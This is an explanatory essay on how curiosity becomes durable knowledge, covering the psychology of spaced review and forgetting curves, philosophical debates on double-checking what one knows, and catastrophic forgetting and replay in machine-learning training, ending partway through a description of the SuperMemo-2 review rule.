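# Sustained attention and revisiting: how curiosity becomes stable knowledge in people and in trained machines

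## What curiosity, attention and stable knowledge mean here

Curiosity is the wish to know the answer to a particular question, whether or not the answer is useful. It can begin and end within a minute. A person wonders why the sky is blue, looks it up, and reads that air molecules scatter blue light several times more strongly than red, so scattered blue light reaches the eye from every part of the sky. The person feels satisfied. A month later, when a child asks the same question, the person remembers looking it up and that the answer had something to do with light, but cannot explain it.

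Psychologists who study learning have long asked what helps people remember an answer once they have found it. One candidate is sustained attention, which means keeping one's mind on a question for minutes or longer and bringing it back when it wanders. Another is revisiting, which means returning to the question after the first encounter by rereading, recalling the answer or working it out again. Engineers who train AI models face a problem that looks similar. A model that has learned one body of material often loses much of it when they train it on another, so they also have to decide what the model should revisit and how often.

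### From wanting an answer to relying on it

Erdemli, Audrin and Sander (2025), in *An Integrative Appraisal Model of Epistemic Curiosity*, treat curiosity as a desire for knowledge for its own sake. On the information-gap account, one of several they review, curiosity arises when a person notices a gap between what they know and what they would like to know. *Boredom and curiosity* contrasts boredom, which pushes people away from monotony towards anything more informative, with curiosity, which pulls them towards the specific information that would fill the gap. Most gaps go unnoticed or don't interest people, and Erdemli and colleagues propose that a gap makes someone curious only if the missing knowledge seems relevant, new and manageable to them.

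If curiosity is the anticipation of a reward, the person with the phone grows more curious as the answer gets closer and less curious once they have it. They are therefore least motivated just when they would need to start working to remember it. But new knowledge can also raise new questions and start the cycle again, a possibility that Erdemli and colleagues take from earlier work by Murayama.

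Finding the answer gave the person a piece of knowledge, but understanding is usually harder to get. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) points out that people can know that it is raining just by looking, without knowing why, whereas understanding something means grasping how it connects with other things. Someone who remembers only the word "scattering" can repeat it to the child, but someone who understands can also work out that a planet without air would have a black sky at noon. The feeling of understanding is a poor guide to whether someone understands. The philosopher Carl Hempel warned that a bad explanation can remove a person's puzzlement and so answer the question in a psychological sense. Henk de Regt later argued that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding.

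Experimental evidence supports that suspicion. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a procedure in which Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood how 48 items work, such as zippers and can openers. After the participants wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, their ratings fell. People overrated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capitals, film plots or recipes. This overconfidence about mechanisms is called the illusion of explanatory depth. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* attributes it to a confusion of levels, in which people who can follow what happens on the surface assume they also understand the mechanism beneath.

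Easy access to answers may make the illusion worse. According to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, people may believe that they "know" whatever a search engine or an AI system could readily tell them. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025) reports seven experiments with 10,462 participants. The results support the theory that people who learn from AI-written summaries risk shallower knowledge than people who search the web, even when the core facts are the same. However, *The calculator analogy* cites four meta-analyses from 2025 that found generally positive effects of language models on students' achievement. It also notes that long-term studies do not yet exist, so neither set of findings shows what these learners retain after months or years.

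Suppose the person does remember the explanation a month later but has forgotten where it came from. Are they still entitled to rely on it? Philosophers call this the problem of forgotten evidence, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory* sets out the main replies. Reliabilists hold that the belief remains justified if a reliable process, here memory, has preserved it. Internalists, who think that justification depends only on what is in the person's mind, can answer that seeming to remember something is itself a reason to believe it, unless there is reason to doubt it. But this reply also appears to justify a belief that someone picked up for no good reason, if they have forgotten how they came to hold it and now seem to remember it.

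### Three tests of stable knowledge

A correct answer counts as stable knowledge if a person can still produce it after a delay and after later learning, and can use it in a new form. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) similarly describes the aim of teaching as durable, flexible knowledge. *Mental Model of Human Learning* (Pan and Bjork, 2020) uses the standard terms "retention" for maintaining knowledge over weeks, months and years, and "transfer" for applying it in situations unlike those in which it was learned.

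The sky question shows how the tests differ. In the delay test, the child asks it again after a month. In the interference test, the person has since learned that deep water looks blue mainly because water absorbs red light, and may now give that answer for the sky. To test a new form, the child could ask why the setting sun is red. The explanation requires no new fact, since light from a low sun crosses far more air, which scatters most of the blue out of the direct beam. A person who has learned one sentence by heart might pass the delay and interference tests and still be unable to explain the red sun.

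The definition must include "correct" because memory keeps errors as well as truths. Many adults, for example, have believed since childhood that the sky is blue because it reflects the sea.

### Performance during study and learning measured later

Soderstrom and Bjork use "performance" for what people can do while they study, and "learning" for the relatively permanent change that shows later, in retention or transfer. Their review collects cases in which performance did not reflect learning, and the oldest involve rats. In 1930 Tolman and Honzik put three groups of rats through a maze every day for 17 days. One group always found food at the end and one never did. The third found none until day 11, and up to then it made as many errors as the unfed group. Once food appeared, its errors fell almost at once to the level of the group that had always been fed, which showed that these rats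 had been learning the maze for days before their performance improved.

Performance during practice can also understate learning. In a 1977 experiment by McCracken and Stelmach, people tried to knock over a barrier with one arm in exactly 200 milliseconds. Some always started from the same distance, and others practised from four different distances. The varied group was less accurate during practice, but did better when everyone was moved to a distance that nobody had practised, both immediately and a day later. Similar reversals occur with written material. *Retrieval-based learning* (Karpicke, 2025) describes the best known, the testing effect, in which people who practise recalling a text do worse after five minutes than people who reread it, but better after a week.

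Most people miss this distinction when they reread. They mistake the ease and familiarity of a second reading for knowledge, but these show only that they recognise the explanation. To answer the child's question, they would have to produce it without the page. People also misjudge how much they will forget over time. In one experiment that Soderstrom and Bjork describe, separate groups studied word pairs and predicted their recall for an immediate test, a test after a day or a test after a week. The predictions were about the same for all three intervals, while actual recall dropped steeply.

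Students' habits fit this picture, though the surveys don't fully agree. In one, 84% listed rereading among their study strategies and 11% listed practising recall. In another, of 472 college students, 90% reported testing themselves, most of them to find gaps in their knowledge. Much of the difference between the surveys probably comes from how the researchers worded the question. The second survey also found that 64% of the students did not go back to material once they felt they had mastered it. If the feeling of mastery comes partly from fluent reading, many of them were stopping too early.

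### Effect sizes

Studies of learning use tests with different scales, so researchers convert their results to a common unit. The effect size *d* is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around the average. Suppose one group averages 70 points on a delayed test, another averages 64, and the standard deviation is 12. Then *d* = (70 − 64) / 12 = 0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average member of the higher-scoring group outscores about 69% of the other group. If the scores varied more, with a standard deviation of 24, the same six-point difference would give a *d* of only 0.25. The variant *g* includes a small correction for small samples.

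Effects can vary widely between trials, even when the average is clearly positive. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* pools 12 trials, with 955 students, of language models as personalised learning aids. The average effect on theoretical knowledge is 0.53, close to the worked example, and the 95% confidence interval for that average runs from 0.13 to 0.94. The effect in a new trial would probably fall within a much wider range, from −0.81, a serious harm, to 1.88, a very large benefit. The reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence as very low.

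### How machine training works

A machine-learning model is a formula containing adjustable numbers called parameters. Training is a search for parameter values that make the formula's outputs correct. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. For each parameter, the gradient gives how fast the loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly. A gradient update moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

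A model with two parameters, *w*₁ and *w*₂, can show this. It turns the inputs (*a*, *b*) into the output *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b*, and both parameters start at 0. Task A has one example, in which the input (1, 1) should produce the output 2. The model first outputs 0, so its loss, the squared error, is (0 − 2)² = 4. The gradient is −4 for each parameter, so an update with a step size of 0.1 moves both from 0 to 0.4. The output rises to 0.8 and the loss falls to 1.44. After a dozen such updates, both parameters are very close to 1 and the model has learned task A.

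Large models learn in the same way, with more of everything. The computer averages the loss over a small group of examples, a batch, before each update, and one complete pass through the data is an epoch. Language models begin with pre-training, in which they predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge collection of text. For a text of *T* tokens the loss is

*L* = −(1/*T*) Σ log *p*(token *k* given the tokens before it),

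and perplexity is *e* raised to the power *L*. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4; lower is better. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller and more specific set of examples, such as questions paired with good replies. In reinforcement learning the model produces attempts of its own, a person or a program scores them, and the updates make high-scoring attempts more likely. When a program can check the answers automatically, as with many mathematics problems, researchers speak of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. "Attention" in transformer models, the design behind most language models, is a computation that weights and combines information from different positions in a text, and is unrelated to the human capacity to keep one's mind on a question.

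Next, the small model is trained on task B, where the input (1, 0) should give 3. Because the second input is 0, *w*₂ does not affect the output and stays at 1, while *w*₁ rises from 1 to 3. The model now solves task B, but for task A's input it gives 3 + 1 = 4, where it used to give 2. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The model has enough capacity for both tasks, since *w*₁ = 3 and *w*₂ = −1 solve them exactly, but training on task B did not reach those values because its loss does not include task A. Alternating updates between the tasks would have reached them. Replay applies this idea by mixing earlier examples into later training.

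The same thing happens at larger scale. In *When to Review*, Atreya, Batra and colleagues (2026) continued pre-training TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, on newly added Wikipedia text alone. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about older text fell from 54.3% to 11.7%, while its accuracy on the new material rose only from 13.1% to 17.0%. Guessing would score 25% if the questions had the usual four options, so the drop may partly reflect how the model answered, and not only what it had forgotten. A model with three billion parameters fell only from 50.2% to 43.0% on the older Wikipedia material, but its score on school mathematics, which had no obvious connection with the new text, halved from 77.6% to 38.8%. The mathematics result comes from a single training run.

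### Limits of the comparison

A person chooses what to return to and knows that they are returning. They can go back to the sky question because something about it bothers them, and can notice along the way that they had it wrong. In machine training, researchers decide how examples are chosen. Even when a program picks them, as in the method that Atreya and colleagues tested, it follows rules and thresholds that the researchers set in advance. This process doesn't require the model to be curious or to know that it has been trained on a text before.

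The delay test has no direct counterpart in machines, because people forget over a month without study, whereas a model stored for a month keeps exactly the same parameters. Further training can erode a model's earlier abilities, so the closest equivalent to a retention interval is the number of updates on other material. The tests of interference and of use in a new form apply to machines more directly. So does the distinction between performance and learning, since a model can reach a very low loss on its training examples and still do badly on new ones.

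Revisiting also affects errors differently in people and in trained models. A person who returns to a doubtful answer can consult a better source, whereas training a model again on a false sentence makes it more likely to reproduce that sentence, unless someone changes the data or the score.

Another difficulty is that language models train on far more language than any human meets. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, which compares people and models on the same reasoning problems, notes this difference and cautions that such comparisons are hard to align perfectly. A review schedule that helps a student learn forty words may therefore do nothing for a model trained on billions, and a benefit to the model would be weak evidence that the schedule helps students.

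## Is it reasonable to reopen a question you have answered?

A geometry lesson in Plato's *Meno* suggests why a person who has the right answer to a question might still have work to do. In the dialogue, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato* dates to about 385 BCE, Socrates and Meno, a visitor to Athens, get stuck trying to work out what virtue is. Socrates then spells out a dilemma that he thinks Meno is hinting at. People can't inquire into what they don't know, because they wouldn't know what to look for, and they have no need to inquire into what they do know. By this argument, someone who has looked up why the sky is blue has no need to return to the question. Socrates rejects the argument and gives the geometry lesson in reply.

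### From a right answer to knowledge

Socrates draws a square with two-foot sides and an area of four square feet, and asks an enslaved boy from Meno's household how long the sides of a square with twice that area would be. The boy confidently says four feet, but that square has an area of sixteen. He tries three feet, which gives nine, and then admits that he doesn't know. Socrates puts four of the original squares together and draws a diagonal across each, so that the diagonals enclose a tilted square in the middle. It contains half of each small square, or two square feet from each, so its area is eight. The boy concludes that the side of the doubled square is the diagonal of the original.

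The boy is right, but Socrates does not yet credit him with knowledge. He tells Meno that the boy's new beliefs are like a dream, and will become exact knowledge if someone asks him the questions "again and again in different ways". Later in the dialogue, Socrates says that a man with a correct opinion about the road to Larisa guides travellers as well as a man who has walked it, for as long as he keeps that opinion. But true opinions, he says, are like the statues of the legendary craftsman Daedalus, which run away unless someone ties them up. They escape from the mind until people "bind them with an account of why they are true".

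Plato mentions repetition and variety together without separating their effects, but the remark about binding suggests that variety matters more. If someone asks the boy fifty times which line gives the eight-foot square, he will soon answer "the diagonal" without thinking. He might then wrongly give the same answer when someone asks for a square with three times the area. If someone instead asks him to double a square of nine square feet, or to explain why the three-foot side failed, he has to go through the reasoning again. That reasoning would tie the opinion down and help him pass the tests of delay and of use in a new form.

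Varied questions would also show how much of the lesson the boy has followed. Socrates insists that he is only asking questions, but he draws the diagonals himself, and for much of the proof the boy only has to agree. Socrates explains the boy's success by claiming that the soul learned everything before birth and now recollects it, but his advice about questioning does not depend on that claim.

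### Can a person who knows still inquire?

The boy has an obvious reason to continue, because he does not yet know. The case is harder when someone already knows the answer. Weatherson (2024), in *Inquiry*, discusses a story by the philosopher Jessica Brown about a surgeon who examines a patient in the morning and decides to remove the diseased left kidney. That afternoon, with the patient under anaesthetic, the surgeon stops to read the notes. A puzzled student asks a nurse whether the surgeon knows which kidney to remove. The nurse replies that of course she knows, but she shouldn't operate before checking, because removing the wrong one would be a disaster.

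The nurse's answer sounds sensible, but it conflicts with a principle defended by the philosopher Jane Friedman. *Why Double-Check?* (Woodard, 2022) quotes her view that people ought not to investigate a question while they know its answer. Walking over to a stove and looking at the dial could be part of a dance, and it counts as inquiry only if the person wants to find something out. Friedman thinks that all forms of wanting to find out, such as curiosity and wondering, involve suspending judgement, which means treating the question as open. It would be very odd, for example, to say that you know who won the 2016 presidential election but are curious who won it. On this view, a person who believes an answer while suspending judgement about it is confused, so curiosity about a question ought to end once the person believes an answer. Since knowing requires believing, people also ought not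 to inquire into what they already know.

In *Checking Again*, Friedman (2019) nevertheless accepts that double-checking is often good practice, even for people who know the answer. Patients about to lose an arm hope that the doctors will look at the chart once more. She explains this by saying that the same evidence can sometimes justify either believing an answer or suspending judgement about it. A surgeon can believe at lunch that the left kidney is the one to operate on, suspend judgement when she opens the file, and believe it again when she closes it. She never holds both attitudes at once, but while she reads the file she no longer believes the answer and so no longer knows it.

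Elise Woodard rejects the idea that checking an answer interrupts one's knowledge of it. She imagines two students in a mathematics exam, Alysha, who has prepared so well that she has time to check her answers, and Brad, who has not. If checking interrupts knowledge, Alysha knows less than Brad in the last minutes, although she is more careful. Woodard argues instead that inquiry requires only some openness to being wrong or to improving one's grounds, which a person can have while still believing the answer. On this view, the surgeon knows throughout that it is the left kidney, and reads the file to get something that knowledge alone did not give her.

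Woodard's examples show what that could be:

- Deming walks back to try a door that she knows she locked, and gains certainty. She may also come to know that she knows.
- Riley solves an equation, gets *x* = 15, and then puts 15 back into the original equation. The check raises Riley's confidence.
- Sam remembers packing a bottle of hot sauce on Monday and is 90% sure of it. He looks in the bag on Thursday, two days before his trip. His belief becomes more resilient, which means that he is less likely to abandon it if new evidence turns up.
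- Carla's team already knows from light microscopy that certain dense bodies exist in blood platelets, and looks for them with an electron microscope as well. Because the two instruments work by different physical processes, the team's belief becomes sensitive to errors that the first method could have missed.

Part of Woodard's evidence comes from ordinary speech. "I know I bought the tickets, but I wonder whether I did" sounds wrong, while it is natural to say that you know you bought them and are double-checking just to be sure. Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath reply that such speakers are in two minds, and everyday usage is probably too loose to settle the matter. They also hold that people who know something can reasonably act as they would if they took it for granted. Woodard considers LeBron, who believes that his train leaves from platform A. Checking is a slight nuisance and boarding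 the wrong train is a somewhat greater one, so he prefers to check. He would not bother if he took platform A for granted, so on this view he doesn't know that his train leaves from there. Woodard answers that Riley and Carla would still want to check even if they assumed they were right, because they want stronger grounds. She concedes that this may not be true of Deming.

Haziza, in *Inquiring and Making Sure*, agrees that such checks can be reasonable but argues that the checker can still be seeking knowledge. People can sensibly pursue a goal they have already reached if they aren't sure they have reached it. Beth knocks on her flatmate's door at seven to wake her, as promised, unaware that the flatmate woke two minutes earlier. Carlos buys tomatoes on the way home because he might have run out, though he has plenty. In the same way, Haziza argues, a surgeon named Evelyn who rereads a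 patient's file after spending the morning on it is making sure that she knows which kidney to operate on. She isn't fully assured that she knows, and she wants that assurance because she wants to know. She rereads the file to secure both the knowledge and the assurance.

This describes Evelyn well. It seems less natural for Carla, who may have no doubt that her team knows. Haziza can reply that a checker always lacks some stronger state, such as complete certainty of knowing. But if the condition is that easy to meet, the account gives little help in deciding which checks are worth making.

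### Choosing a check that could reveal an error

Weatherson's account is more helpful for making that choice. In it, beliefs are what people start from when they inquire into something else. This creates a puzzle, because the surgeon could reason "it is the left kidney, therefore it is the left kidney" and close the inquiry at once. The reasoning is valid and she knows the premise, but it would not reveal a mistake if she had made one. To find out whether she has misremembered the morning, she must set her memory aside and use another source.

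Florian, who weighs his coffee beans each morning, faces the same choice when he begins to wonder whether his best scale is accurate. He can't test its reading of 24 grams against that same reading, but he can test it with a cheaper backup scale, even though he trusts that one less. Weatherson, drawing on the philosopher Guido Melchior, says that the aim of a check is sensitivity, meaning that the result would probably have been different if the belief had been false.

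Repeating the original method is only a partial check. Adding up a column of figures twice in the same way may catch a slip, but if the method is faulty, the second total will be wrong too. For this reason Weatherson thinks that when a well-informed colleague disagrees with you, you have reason to work the question out by a different method. In one of Weatherson's examples, a woman has already calculated a result by two techniques before she hears of the disagreement. In a case like hers, you can usually show your working without reopening the question.

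A probability calculation makes the difference between a new source and a second look precise. Suppose the surgeon's degree of belief that it is the left kidney is 0.90. She consults a source that is independent of her memory and 90% reliable, so that it names the correct kidney nine times out of ten, whichever one that is. If it names the left kidney, her new degree of belief should be

(0.90 × 0.90) / (0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10) = 0.81 / 0.82 ≈ 0.99.

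Counting cases gives the same result. Among 1,000 surgeons with such a belief, 900 are right and 100 are wrong. The source confirms the belief of 810 who are right and 10 who are wrong, so 810 of the 820 confirmed beliefs are true. For the other 180 surgeons, the source indicates the opposite kidney. Half of them were right, so their degree of belief should fall to 0.50, and they should not operate until they know more. The check stops 90 of the 100 surgeons who were about to remove the wrong kidney.

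Now suppose that the surgeon only goes over the same memory again. She will recall the left kidney whether or not the memory is correct, so her odds of being right remain 9 to 1 and her degree of belief remains 0.90. Many real checks fall between these cases. If the second source repeats the first source's mistakes half the time, perhaps because one clerk typed both records, then agreement raises the odds to about 16 to 1 and the degree of belief to about 0.94.

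Brown's surgeon formed her belief by examining the patient, so checking the notes protects her against misremembering the examination. Evelyn, the other surgeon, learned which kidney it was from the file and goes back to the same file. She can discover that she misread or misremembered it, but to discover that the file itself is wrong she would need another source, such as the original scan.

The calculation covers only whether an answer is true. Weatherson also mentions returning to a question to understand the answer, which often calls for a different search. Someone who wants to know why an assassin killed Franz Ferdinand in Sarajevo would study the history of Austria-Hungary and Serbia rather than look for more proof that he died. Reading a second website about why the sky is blue might raise a person's confidence in the answer, but working out why the setting sun is red, the kind of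 varied question Socrates recommends, would do more for their understanding.

### When to stop

None of this justifies endless checking. Friedman describes someone who turns off the stove after breakfast and checks the dial on the way out. Once outside, the person begins to doubt and goes back to look again. They then hold a hand over the burner, call a neighbour, and call a friend in case the neighbour is unreliable. The checking plainly wastes time, but Friedman asks whether anything is wrong with it as a way of finding out the truth, since each test is new and adds evidence. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1967 that, on average, people cannot do worse by gathering more evidence before they act, as long as gathering it takes no time, money or effort.

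Friedman answers by returning to suspended judgement. At some point the evidence becomes too good to justify treating the question as open. Suppose you have been chatting with Joe at a party and step out of the room for snacks. If you then told someone that you had no view on whether Joe was at the party, they would think you had misunderstood something. The person checking the stove eventually reaches a similar position, and can keep checking only by adopting a doubt that the evidence does not support. Friedman does not say how many checks this takes, and allows that it may depend on what is at stake. She suggests that it happens roughly when people are fully aware that they know the answer. It is still fine for them to learn more by accident, for example if the building's superintendent happens to ring and mentions that the stove is off.

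Anyone who agrees with Woodard that inquiry doesn't require suspended judgement will not accept this explanation. A simpler one is that each further check improves the evidence by less but takes just as much time. In the surgeon's case, a first independent confirmation raises her degree of belief from 0.90 to about 0.988, a second to 0.9986 and a third to 0.9998, so the gain shrinks from almost nine percentage points to about one and then to about a tenth of one. This also explains why a surgeon should check more often than someone choosing a train, since a small chance of error matters more when the error would be terrible. Friedman would regard this as an account of why checking becomes impractical, and it leaves open her question about what is wrong with checking when time doesn't matter.

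Repeating the same test is even harder to justify. Weatherson continues Brown's story with a surgeon who lifts the scalpel, puts it down and reads the notes for the seventeenth time in seventeen minutes. The nurse's defence sounded sensible at first but now sounds absurd. The surgeon first reread the notes in case she had misremembered them from the morning, but by the seventeenth reading the only error left to rule out is that she misread the same page sixteen times. Friedman also says that repeating a test may help at first but soon becomes idle.

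For some people, doubt grows even though the evidence has not changed. Friedman sets compulsive checking, a symptom of obsessive-compulsive disorder, apart from her main argument, but she outlines one explanation of it, citing work by Rachman and by van den Hout and Kindt. People with the disorder can spend hours checking a single switch. According to this explanation, they see that it is off but soon can't properly recall its position. They lose the information they gain at each check, so after many checks they know no more than at the start. If this is right, another look gives them only brief relief, because their memory of having looked has failed. A note made at the first check would address that failure more directly.

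Sam checks his bag once on Thursday for the opposite reason, so that he won't feel the need to check again before he leaves. Students who reread a page whenever they feel unsure of it may be closer to the person at the switch, but repetition can also make a statement more believable without adding evidence for it.

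## Models of forgetting and when to review

How soon a person should return to an answer depends on how quickly they forget it. Brown's surgeon has good reason to reread her notes after a morning away, but little reason to a minute after closing them. Psychologists have measured forgetting since 1880, and their models now help software schedule reviews.

### The forgetting curve

The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus was the only subject of his own memory experiments. He learned rows of thirteen nonsense syllables until he could recite them, waited, and then learned them again. He measured his memory by savings, the share of the original effort that relearning no longer required. Someone who needed 25 repetitions at first and 20 the next day has saved 5 out of 25, or 20%. Ebbinghaus's savings fell quickly at first and then more slowly, to about 58% after twenty minutes, 34% after a day,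 and 21% after a month.

In *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve*, Murre and Dros (2015) repeated Ebbinghaus’s experiment with Dros as the subject. He spent about 70 hours learning lists of 104 syllables and relearning each one after an interval of between 20 minutes and 31 days. His curve of savings, or how much faster he relearned a list than he first learned it, resembled the original. Murre and Dros concluded that the curve is probably not quite smooth, because savings seem to jump upwards at 24 hours, which some researchers attribute to sleep. Savings differ from the chance of recall, because a person may be unable to recall any of a list and still relearn it faster than a new one.

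Researchers haven't settled on an exact formula for the forgetting curve. Ridgeway, Mozer and Bowles (2017) describe an analysis in which Rubin and Wenzel fitted 105 formulas to 210 published data sets, and four of the formulas did about equally well. Many models use either an exponential curve, on which a memory loses the same fraction of its strength every day, or a power curve, on which it loses the same fraction each time its age doubles. The two can look alike over a week, but after years much more of the memory remains on a power curve.

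### Why a gap between encounters can help

A power curve is part of ACT-R, a computational theory of the mind developed by John Anderson at Carnegie Mellon University. In ACT-R, every encounter with an item leaves its own trace. A trace of age *t* has the strength *t*^(−*d*), where *d* is its decay rate. The item's activation *m* is the logarithm of the summed strengths:

*m* = ln(*t*₁^(−*d*₁) + *t*₂^(−*d*₂) + … + *t*ₙ^(−*d*ₙ)).

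The probability of recall is 1 / (1 + *e*^((*τ* − *m*)/*s*)). It is one half when activation *m* equals the threshold *τ*, and the noise value *s* determines how sharply it changes around that point.

In the standard version, all traces decay at the same rate. If two people each meet a Japanese word four times, one at ten-second intervals and the other on four successive days, and each takes a test a week after their last encounter, the equation predicts slightly worse recall for the second person because their earlier traces are older. Experiments usually find better recall when encounters are spread out. *Rapid Prototyping of Event-Driven Contextual Memory in the ACT-Up Cognitive Architecture* (Thomson and Lebiere, 2026) lists this spacing effect among the patterns that the standard equation misses.

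Pavlik and Anderson, in *An ACT-R Model of the Spacing Effect*, solved the problem by letting the decay rate of each new trace depend on how active the item already is:

*d* = *c* *e*^*m* + *a*.

A trace formed while the memory is still strong decays quickly, and one formed after the memory has weakened lasts longer. Fitting the model to an experiment in which 40 people learned Japanese vocabulary gave *a* = 0.167, *c* = 0.232, *s* = 0.252 and *τ* = −0.669. Forgetting was slower between sessions than within one, so the model multiplies the time between sessions by 0.031. A day then counts as about 45 minutes, and a week as a little over five hours.

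With these values, the two schedules come out as follows.

| Encounter | Decay rate, ten seconds apart | Strength a week later | Decay rate, a day apart | Strength a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.193 | 0.167 | 0.182 |
| 2 | 0.325 | 0.041 | 0.229 | 0.099 |
| 3 | 0.417 | 0.016 | 0.260 | 0.075 |
| 4 | 0.475 | 0.009 | 0.281 | 0.063 |
| Total strength | | 0.26 | | 0.42 |
| Probability of recall | | 6% | | 31% |

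The massed learner's last three encounters add little to recall a week later. But a minute after the fourth encounter, the model predicts a 94% chance of recall for the massed learner and 86% for the spaced learner. It therefore reproduces the gap between performance during study and later learning. With a fixed decay rate of 0.25 for every trace, recall after a week would be 17% for the massed schedule and 14% for the spaced one, so the spaced schedule's advantage comes entirely from the changed decay rule.

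The percentages are extrapolations, since nobody in the experiment followed a four-day schedule. Participants practised each word up to eight times in one session, with 2, 14 or 98 trials between repetitions, and took tests one or seven days later. Wider spacing lowered their scores during the session but raised them on the later tests, and the benefit grew with the number of repetitions. The model's predictions were typically within five percentage points of the observed scores, although they were too low for words practised eight times at the middle spacing.

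*Optimizing Memory Retention with Cognitive Models*, by Lindsey, Mozer and colleagues, compares the Pavlik-Anderson model, which explains spacing effects by faster decay, with the multiscale context model. In the multiscale context model, a memory includes the context in which it was studied, such as the person's mood and recent thoughts, and recall is easier when the context at the test is similar. Two sessions a minute apart share nearly the same context, while sessions weeks apart give the person two different contexts that the test might match. Both models fit the results of spacing experiments, so a good fit does not establish that faster decay is the cause.

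### Is the latest encounter all that matters?

A much simpler explanation is that people who spread out their reviews have usually seen the material more recently. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Ray Barman, Starenky and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which this mechanism operates. The program stores facts as embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network produces so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. To recall a fact, it finds the stored list closest to the query's list.

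When Ray Barman and colleagues weakened memories with age but stored nothing to compete with them, the exponent of the forgetting curve was only 0.009, compared with about 0.5 in people. It rose to 0.46 after they added 10,000 distracting sentences. A faded memory is still the best match when nothing competes with it, but in a crowded store another item can easily match better. The researchers acknowledge that they reached the human-like value by tuning the settings.

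For the spacing test, Ray Barman and colleagues stored 100 facts three times each and tested recall on day 30, among 25,000 distractors. Older traces received more random noise. Recall was 99% for facts with repetitions spread over two weeks, compared with 38% for two days, 29% for two hours and 23% for two minutes. People show the same order, but here it arose because the last repetition in the two-week schedule was about half as old at the test as the last one in the massed schedule, and so much less noisy. The two-hour and two-minute schedules were almost identical on a scale of 30 days, and the difference between their scores was smaller than the variation between runs. The researchers acknowledge that the result does not distinguish an effect of spacing from a rule that the latest trace dominates.

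In the studies by Glenberg and by Cepeda and colleagues that Lindsey and colleagues analyse, participants studied material twice, with different gaps between the sessions, and took a test a fixed time after the second session. The latest memory trace was therefore equally old in every group, while the earlier trace was older in the groups with longer gaps. Recall typically rose rapidly as the gap lengthened, reached a peak and then declined gradually, so the age of the latest trace cannot be the only factor that affects recall. On a scale of months, the best gap can double what people retain compared with massed study.

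Recency cannot fully explain these results, but it still matters in practice. A student who spreads reviews over the month before a fixed exam date benefits from both the spacing and the recency of the last review.

### A fast store and a slow store

Models of memory traces treat each fact separately, but people also have to fit new facts into what they already know. In 1995, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the brain does this with two complementary learning systems. The hippocampus, deep in the brain, quickly records individual experiences. The neocortex, the brain's outer layer, changes slowly and extracts general patterns from many experiences.

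A small calculation shows why it would be hard for one store to do both jobs. A learner who has only seen flying birds would estimate the chance that a bird can fly at 1. With each new bird, the learner moves the estimate part of the way towards the latest case. After one penguin, a fast learner who moves it 90% of the way will put the chance at 0.1. A slow learner who moves it only 5% of the way will have a more sensible estimate, 0.95, but will barely have registered the penguin.

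The slow learner also needs to see exceptions mixed with ordinary cases. If it meets twenty penguins in a row, its estimate falls to 0.36. If it meets nine flying birds for each penguin, the estimate stays near 0.9. A neural network, which can use more than one feature, can also learn from such a mixture that penguins are an exception. In a simulation by McClelland and his colleagues, training a network only on penguins damaged its knowledge of other animals, while interleaved training let it learn about penguins with little harm. The damage has the same cause as catastrophic forgetting in the two-parameter model described earlier.

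On this theory, the hippocampus stores the memory of the penguin separately from similar memories. During rest and sleep, it replays that memory interleaved with memories of other birds, and the neocortex gradually adjusts. The theory gives a reason to expect knowledge to stabilize over many separate occasions, but it doesn't specify how many days a student should wait, and the replay it describes happens without any decision to review.

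The transfer between the stores must also preserve differences between similar memories. When Ray Barman and colleagues compressed a store of 100 visual categories by averaging neighbouring embeddings, they saved 62.5% of the space, but the loss of earlier categories roughly quadrupled. They conclude that the brain cannot be consolidating memories simply by merging similar ones.

Research on single cells suggests another reason why closely packed repetitions are inefficient. *The right time to learn* (Smolen, Zhang and Byrne, 2016) reviews experiments on slices of rat hippocampus in which bursts of electrical stimulation strengthened the connections between nerve cells. Repeating the burst after 10 or 40 minutes added nothing, while repeating it after 60 or 90 minutes strengthened the connections further. In nerve cells from the sea slug *Aplysia*, five five-minute doses of the neurotransmitter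 serotonin, 20 minutes apart, produced a change that lasted more than a day, which a continuous 25-minute dose did not do reliably. Fruit flies learned a response to a smell better with 15-minute gaps between training sessions than with one-minute gaps, even with the same total training time.

One interpretation is that a cell needs time to finish the chemical work that one stimulus starts before another can add to it. This supports the idea that timing itself matters, apart from how recently training ended. But the gaps in these experiments last minutes or hours, so they do not explain why the best gap for remembering vocabulary for a year is weeks long.

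### From a curve to a schedule

People needed review schedules before psychologists had agreed on a model of forgetting. In his master's thesis, *Optimization of learning*, Wozniak (1990) recalls writing the first SuperMemo program in December 1987, after noticing that the useful interval between reviews grew by a roughly constant factor. His rule, SuperMemo-2, became the basis for the flashcard program Anki.

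After each review, the learner grades the answer from 0 to 5. Brown University's *03 Mnemonics II*, a set of lecture slides, lists the grades: 5 is perfect, 4 correct with hesitation, 3 correct with difficulty, 2 wrong but close, 1 wrong and hazy, and 0 a complete blackout. Each card has an ease factor *E*, which begins at 2.5. In the form used by Atreya and colleagues, who apply the rule to the training examples of language models, a grade of *q* has these effects:

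- The ease factor changes by 0.1 − (5 − *q*)(0.08 + 0.02(5 − *q*)), but never falls below 1.3.
- If *q* is 3 or more, the next interval is 1 day after the first success in a row and 6 days after the second. After that, it is the previous interval multiplied by *E* and rounded up.
- If *q* is below 3, the count of successes returns to zero and the next interval is 1 day.

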